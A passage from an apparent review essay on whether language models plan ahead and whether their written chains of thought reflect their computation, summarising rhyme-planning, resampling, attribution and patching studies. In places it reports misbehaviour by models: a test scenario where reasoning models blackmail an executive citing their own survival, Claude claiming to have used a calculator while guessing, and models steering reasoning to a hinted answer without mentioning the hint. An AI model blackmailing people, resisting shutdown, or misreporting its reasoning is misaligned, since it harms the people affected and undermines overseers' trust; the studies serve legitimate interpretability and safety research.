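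| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models seem to hold that information there because the line break attends to the word before it, and they seem to return to that word when generating the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that matters for the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for most of the transfer.

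Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, so the 67% is imprecise, but the difference from the other models is too large to be sampling error. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so their test shows that Gemma carries the required sound forward but doesn't show that it chooses a word such as "rabbit" and writes toward it.

Size explains part of the difference between Claude and the open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-2B completed the rhyming task by improvising. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked almost only at the last position before the rhyming word. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. But Llama-3.1-70B,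 which is much larger than Gemma-3-27B, doesn't use the line break either, so differences in design or training must matter too.

### Why another study finds planning in every model

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from tests of 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a "universal mechanism". For each pair of rhymes, they added a steering vector at the end of the first line. Steering at the line's last word worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Their results therefore agree with Ma and Rui's on where the information acts.

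The disagreement is about what counts as a plan. If a model looks back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme, changing the activations at "fright" will change the rhyme even if the model has not planned it. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line favoured that rhyme.

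In one couplet, the first line ends in "wing", and Gemma-2-9B continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the model is steered toward "-ight" rhymes, it instead writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Golden" makes "light" likely even without the first line. But the model could have selected "light" just before writing "bathed" or "golden", so the test does not show that it planned the whole line.

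Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line when they tested for backward planning, so that line could determine the rhyme regardless of what the second line contained. Their test could miss weak preparation that Maar and colleagues' test would detect. Together, the results suggest that preparation over a few words is common and planning a whole line is much rarer.

### From single words to sub-problems

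The rhyme and article experiments show that a transformer can represent a future word and fit the text before it to that word. An outline for the pens problem would need several parts, each placed after the parts it depends on. A solver would also have to work out the sub-problems, whereas the first line of a couplet supplies the required sound.

Models don't appear to plan words with a general mechanism that could also handle sub-problems. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to planning the answer to a question. Llama-3.1-70B's failure to use the line break and Claude's planning of "rabbit" are therefore both weak evidence about whether either model outlines a calculation before writing it.

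Training may affect the two kinds of planning differently. During pretraining, the correct preceding words are always in the text, so the penalty for failing to prepare for a later word is small. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan, because a model has to continue from its own text. But a reasoning model can also write down its outline, as with the planning phrases that Wang and colleagues counted, which reduces the need to keep one in its activations.

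Some studies find information about actions or operations, which are closer to sub-problems than words are. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. A model can make such a decision early and still choose its reasoning steps one at a time.

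Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report evidence of something closer to an outline. Their probes recovered sequences of several planned moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it navigated a grid. Activations from before the reasoning contained more information about distant moves, while the information in those from after it was more concentrated on the next move. This suggests that the model doesn't always plan only a short way ahead, although a probe might also compute a route from the grid's layout instead of decoding the model's plan.

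Before Ye and colleagues' small model wrote a solution to an arithmetic problem, it already contained information about which quantities it would need. This information amounts to a list of sub-problems, and the model could still choose each step from that list as it wrote.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for a plan of operations in Llama-3.3-70B using pairs of word problems, one of which needs an extra operation. In the pens example, one problem might ask for the total of 24 and 30, and the other might add 10 loose pens. They gave the model the longer problem with a written solution that stopped at 54, then replaced the activations at the end of the solution with those from the shorter problem, for which 54 is the answer. Doing this at layer 36 made the model much more likely to stop and give its answer (0.88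 on a scale where 1 is the full effect), but doing it at layer 30 had little effect (0.08).

The researchers conclude that layers 22 to 36 form a plan of operations. The experiment shows that the activations reflect which operations a problem requires, but not that the model had arranged them before it began. At the end of a written solution, the model only has to determine whether a step is missing, and a model that chose each step as it went would have to do that too.

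A more direct test would adapt Ma and Rui's patching method, which they have not yet applied to multi-step reasoning. Researchers could take two problems that begin with the same calculation and then diverge, and copy the activations from the end of one question into a run on the other. If the model wrote the shared step and then followed the later steps of the problem the activations came from, it would have used an outline formed before the first step. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model can attend to the question again before each step and recompute the remaining steps.

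## Interventions on the written steps

Researchers can also intervene on the text a model has written. They change one step of a chain of thought, let the model carry on, and see what else changes. Suppose a model has written the first three lines of the pens solution, ending with 24 + 30 = 54. There are several ways to test whether it goes on to use the 54:

| Intervention | Sign that the line matters | What the test can miss |
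|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | Later lines or the answer go wrong | The model may write the line again, or work out 54 without writing it |
| Change 54 to 57 | The model continues to 19 and 38 | The model may notice the error and repair it |
| Resample, so that the model writes something else there and continues | Some answers become more or less common | A line that the model nearly always writes sooner or later will seem unimportant |
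| Block attention to the line | Predictions for later lines change | A later line may repeat the 54, and the network never met such gaps in training |
| Stop after the line and demand an answer | The answer first comes out right here | A line that only prepares later work has no effect yet |

A positive result shows that the text affects what follows, which is less than showing that the text describes the computation.

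### Thought Anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the most important sentences in solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled reasoning model. They chose ten problems from the MATH benchmark that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences per solution. Another language model sorted the sentences into eight categories, including planning, recalling facts, calculating, and managing uncertainty, which covers backtracking.

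Their first method is resampling. They cut a solution just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers. They also collect 100 continuations with the sentence in place. Some of the new continuations start with nearly the same sentence, so the comparison uses only those that start with a different one:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S)].

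The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model reaches 36 in 90% of continuations with the sentence and in 60% without it. If we group all wrong answers together, the sentence's importance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. A sentence that doesn't change the distribution of answers scores 0.

Under resampling, planning and uncertainty sentences consistently scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and prompted it for an answer, calculations scored highest. Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things. Once a model has written that it will convert a number to decimal, it will do the conversion in nearly every continuation, so under resampling the plan gets the high score. The result itself appears in the calculation, so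 that sentence scores higher when the model has to answer immediately.

In one solution, resampling reveals a turning point that a test demanding an immediate answer misses. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal instead, and it eventually gets 419,430 and from that the correct answer of 19. Accuracy under resampling jumps at sentence 13, before the model has calculated anything new.

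The second method measures attention. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and these tend to be the same sentences across receiver heads. The heads attend most to sentences about planning, uncertainty and checking. Ablating them lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did. However, a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets.

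The third method blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and measures how much the model's predictions change for each later sentence. This gives a score for every pair of sentences, like the arrows in a dependency graph. In the 66666 solution, these scores link the sentence that introduces the recheck of "20 bits" to the one that states the conflict with 19, and then to the explanation of the error.

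The three methods agree only loosely. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, although the blocked-attention correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. The main finding is therefore best read as a result about resampling. It is consistent with the idea that naming a sub-problem shapes a solution more than solving that sub-problem does, but the planning category covers any statement about what to do next, so the finding isn't specific to splitting a problem.

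### Steps that come back after deletion

If someone removes a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model often restates the idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples until the sentence's content stays out of the rest of the text. The number of attempts this takes is the sentence's resilience. The paper then measures the sentence's importance using only the continuations without that content.

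They tried this on a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive, using 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Under ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. Under the stricter measure, sentences about self-preservation, such as one about the model's survival taking precedence, were gone after one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect on the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences mattered more. Some were hard to remove and had large effects once they were gone, so a single deletion would have understated their influence.

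Another weakness of hand edits is that the model may ignore text because it would never have written it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Some were foreign to the model, either handwritten or taken from other chains of thought, and others the model produced itself when resampled at that point. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the foreign sentences but only 11% of its own. Effects on the final decision were mostly near zero for foreign sentences and much larger for resampled ones. A model that ignores a researcher's "57" might therefore still rely on a "54" it wrote itself.

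### Causal scores and the structure of the text

If a model uses its written steps as a reader would expect, blocking attention to a step should mainly affect the steps that build on it. Lee and colleagues tested this by using scores from the blocked-attention method to predict the arrows in their ReasoningFlow graphs, which record how each step of a text relates to earlier ones. For QwQ-32B's solutions to AIME problems, the scores predicted the arrows better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it.

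The network's dependencies may really differ from those in the text, but measurement problems could produce the same result. Removing a sentence can change the model's choice of words in neighbouring sentences even when their logic doesn't depend on it, which would make distance dominate the scores. The automatic graphs also have many wrong arrows. Lee and colleagues did not test the resampling scores in this comparison. A fairer test would compare pairs of steps that are equally far apart and check whether the scores are higher for pairs with an inference arrow.

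Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer another way to score pairs of steps. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one unit of the question or the reasoning at a time, keeps everything else as the model wrote it, and measures how probable each later unit still is. A linear model turns the results into scores:

log P(unit t) ≈ Σ β_s,t × (1 if unit s is present, 0 if not) + constant.

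When one line is deleted at a time, β is essentially the resulting drop in log probability. If deleting the line with 54 lowers the average log probability of the tokens in "54 ÷ 3 = 18" from −0.1 to −1.3, that line gets a score of 1.2 for its effect on the next line.

AttriCoT keeps the later text fixed when it deletes a step, so the model cannot restate that step. It needs only one forward pass per unit, whereas resampling each sentence of a 144-sentence solution 100 times takes 14,400 continuations. However, AttriCoT explains only the text the model happened to write, while resampling covers other directions the model might have taken.

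The researchers compared AttriCoT with the blocked-attention method on four models and five datasets. For each unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, beginning with those that a method ranked highest, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. A larger area under this curve means a better ranking. These are the results for GSM8K and for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles:

| Model | GSM8K, AttriCoT | GSM8K, blocked attention | ZebraLogic, AttriCoT | ZebraLogic, blocked attention |
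|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 277.1 | 273.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 347.6 | 335.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen3 8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 174.2 | 173.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 291.7 | 292.4 |

AttriCoT has a clear lead for some models on GSM8K but almost none on the logic puzzles. The test also suits AttriCoT because the test deletes text, as AttriCoT does when computing its scores, whereas the other method leaves the text in place and hides it. The comparison has no baseline that ranks the nearest steps first, so Lee and colleagues' objection could also apply to AttriCoT.

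### How often models follow a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in solutions that had led to a correct answer, cut off everything after it, and made the model continue. They counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer. The table gives that rate, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

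| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The first two models followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them. The reasoning model recovered from most errors, which is consistent with its training. However, its figures are less comparable with the others because its solutions were filtered by length.

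The datasets also received different edits. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators in GSM8K but inserted false claims in the other two. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of edit type, they ran more tests with Gemma. False claims on GSM8K misled it only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in BBH's multi-step arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal, and Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to it. The type of edit can matter too, since false claims in the same arithmetic problems misled Gemma only 18.6% of the time. The clearest evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from within MMLU, where the format and type of edit were the same for every subject, yet the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

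The BBH figures are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of the labels and found that the automatic scoring had marked many correct BBH answers as errors. In a random subsample, they put the rate at 24% for BBH, 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order is the same but the differences are smaller.

Jia and Mu call the text on easy tasks "decorative", a stronger claim than their test supports. If a solution contains a wrong 57, a model can recompute 24 + 30 from the question and write 54 in the next line. It has then ignored one wrong step but may still depend on the others. The researchers distinguish whether the text constrains the answer, which they measure, from whether it reflects the internal computation. They also note that a model that ignores an error may still have reasoned as it wrote.

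### The same step edited in text and in activations

A text edit changes everything the model can read about a step, so the model may respond to the edit even if it didn't rely on the original in the same way. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with activation patching on the same steps. Each problem is a chain of two to six lookups among facts about made-up words, such as "the r of X is Y", and the model writes down each intermediate word. Every step has an alternative word that leads to a known different answer. The text edit replaces the original word with this alternative, while activation patching leaves the text unchanged and copies in the activations from a run where the model had written the alternative.

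For Qwen3-4B, text editing produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, patching at layer 8 in 76.9%, and patching at a random position in 11.3%. The gap between text editing and layer-8 patching was largest on two-hop problems, at 20 percentage points, and shrank to about 7 points on six-hop problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps.

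Patching may also understate how much the answer depends on the stated steps. A patch at layer 8 does not change information that later positions have already taken from the original word in lower layers. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer must depend on, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The true figure for stated steps may well lie between the results of the two tests.

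Qwen3-1.7B had lower scores, and its patching score fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the weaker model's text becomes narration on longer problems. A simpler explanation is that the model makes more mistakes on these problems, because after a change to an early step it has to get every remaining lookup right to reach the predicted answer. A model that gets 80% of lookups right would complete five in a row only 33% of the time. The text-editing score was 9 to 19 points above the patching score at every length, so it must also have fallen, as this explanation predicts.

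### Steps written after the answer has settled

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three models after each sentence, made them answer, and recorded their confidence. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning text, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

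To check that the two parts of the text differ in influence, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems by up to 5. This is how often the model still gave its original answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no effect on the answer. This fits the first row but not the second, where errors in the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers. The conditions also differ in both the position of the errors and what else the model could read. In the right-hand column, it could still read a complete and correct derivation before the altered part, while in the left-hand column it saw only the damaged derivation.

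The study kept only solutions in which reasoning had clearly improved on an immediate answer, so its results don't cover easy questions that the model could answer at once. The boundary marks where an answer becomes available, which may not be where the model takes the decisive step. In the 66666 solution, that step came in sentence 13, well before the model had worked out the answer, 19. A solution can thus contain many sub-problems that affect the answer, followed by a long stretch of similar-looking ones that have little effect.

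### Steps that look important

The previous methods measure importance by experiment, but most people who assess a chain of thought just read it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell which steps matter, using language models as the readers. They measured each step's advantage, which is the change it makes to the probability of the model's final answer:

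advantage = P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step).

They estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at every step. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake, and the two sentences look equally promising from their wording alone. The probability doesn't change after the first, which is about the problem setup, but rises from about 52% to 94% after the second, which is about the coordinates of a point.

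In the main test, on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers asked other models to pick out these steps and scored their rankings on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would get only about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but only 0.07 to 0.10 on correct ones. Wrong solutions are easier partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer. In the AttriCoT study, models asked to rank earlier steps by their influence also did much worse than either causal method.

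But a step with a low advantage can still be necessary. If a model can reliably solve the pens problem, it will reach 36 from any point in the solution, so every line has an advantage of zero. The line with 54 is still necessary if the model uses it. A reader who marks that line as important has correctly identified a logical dependency, even though the outcome was not in doubt there. The study is therefore strong evidence that readers can't find the turning points of a solution, but weaker evidence about whether they can identify its sub-problems.

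A model's internal states can reveal some things that the wording of its reasoning does not. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on Jacobian lens readings to separate faithful from unfaithful chains of thought. For Qwen3, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.75 over five datasets, compared with 0.58 for a language model that read the text and 0.5 for guessing. The classifier learns what counts as faithful from its training labels, so it can be no better than those labels.

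### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An edit to the text can show that a model uses a written number, but not what the network does with it. For that, Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "36+59=". They found two paths that work in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the result. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to features for a sum near 92.
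- The other path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to features for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The traced paths don't carry a one. They use the size estimate instead, which rules out 85, the answer that adding the digits without a carry would give.

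The explanation and the computation both split the problem and include the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but they otherwise split it differently. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add by getting sums right, so nothing in training makes its explanation match its computation.

This example is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it may seem, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. The explanation therefore could not have affected how the model computed the answer. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", later forward passes could have read the 1 and added it to the tens.

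The same study also traced three chains of thought, with mixed results. To find the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. The other two chains required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator but apparently guessed. In the other, the user had suggested an answer, and the model adjusted its steps to reach it.

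### The dispute over where the reasoning happens

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues in a position paper that researchers should treat hidden states as the main object of study. The paper compares three explanations of why reasoning helps:

- The reasoning takes place mainly in a sequence of hidden states, and the text is only a partial view of it.
- The reasoning takes place mainly in the written steps.
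- Extra computation helps, whatever form it takes.

Wang considers the first explanation the best default. Hidden states can contain information about whether an answer is right before the model writes it, and researchers have improved reasoning by steering a few internal features without having the model write out steps. Chains of thought often leave out things that influenced the answer. Extra computation clearly helps, but it doesn't explain why particular internal states matter so much. Wang allows exceptions for tasks where the answer has to depend on the written steps, for instance when a separate program takes them as input, and notes that many of the studies changed the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together.

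The main reply is that a text can be necessary to a computation without describing all of it. Macar and colleagues made this point in 2025, before the position paper, by distinguishing text that affects a model's behaviour from text that explains its internals. Du and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Levy and colleagues (2025), who treat the chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", closer to working memory than to a report.

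Macar and colleagues found that a model's written steps can affect its answer without showing a reader why the model favours it. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours answer B, and selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted wrong answer but did not mention the hint. They then put the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

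Wang describes what would count as strong evidence that a model relies on its written steps, and existing results provide some of it. Changing the content of a step should change the answer predictably, as it did in most of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookups. The same amount of text without content should help less than the steps do. This was true of the rows of dots that researchers tried in 2022, although filler tokens do help some newer models. Finally, the answer should not be settled in the hidden states before the text reaches it. Xu and colleagues' probes suggest that it isn't when a model counts digits, but that it often is on common-sense questions. These results come from different models and tasks, so they aren't a single test, but they make it unlikely that one explanation fits every problem.

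For problems with several dependent calculations, the two positions are easier to reconcile than the paper's title suggests. Suppose a model has written 54 and 18 and is about to subtract. If a researcher changes the 18 to 21 and the model answers 33, it has used the written number, so the text was part of the computation. The network may still subtract much as Claude adds 36 and 59, with one path for the size of the result and another for its last digit. The written line would then give the correct inputs and output of that step but leave out how the network got from one to the other.
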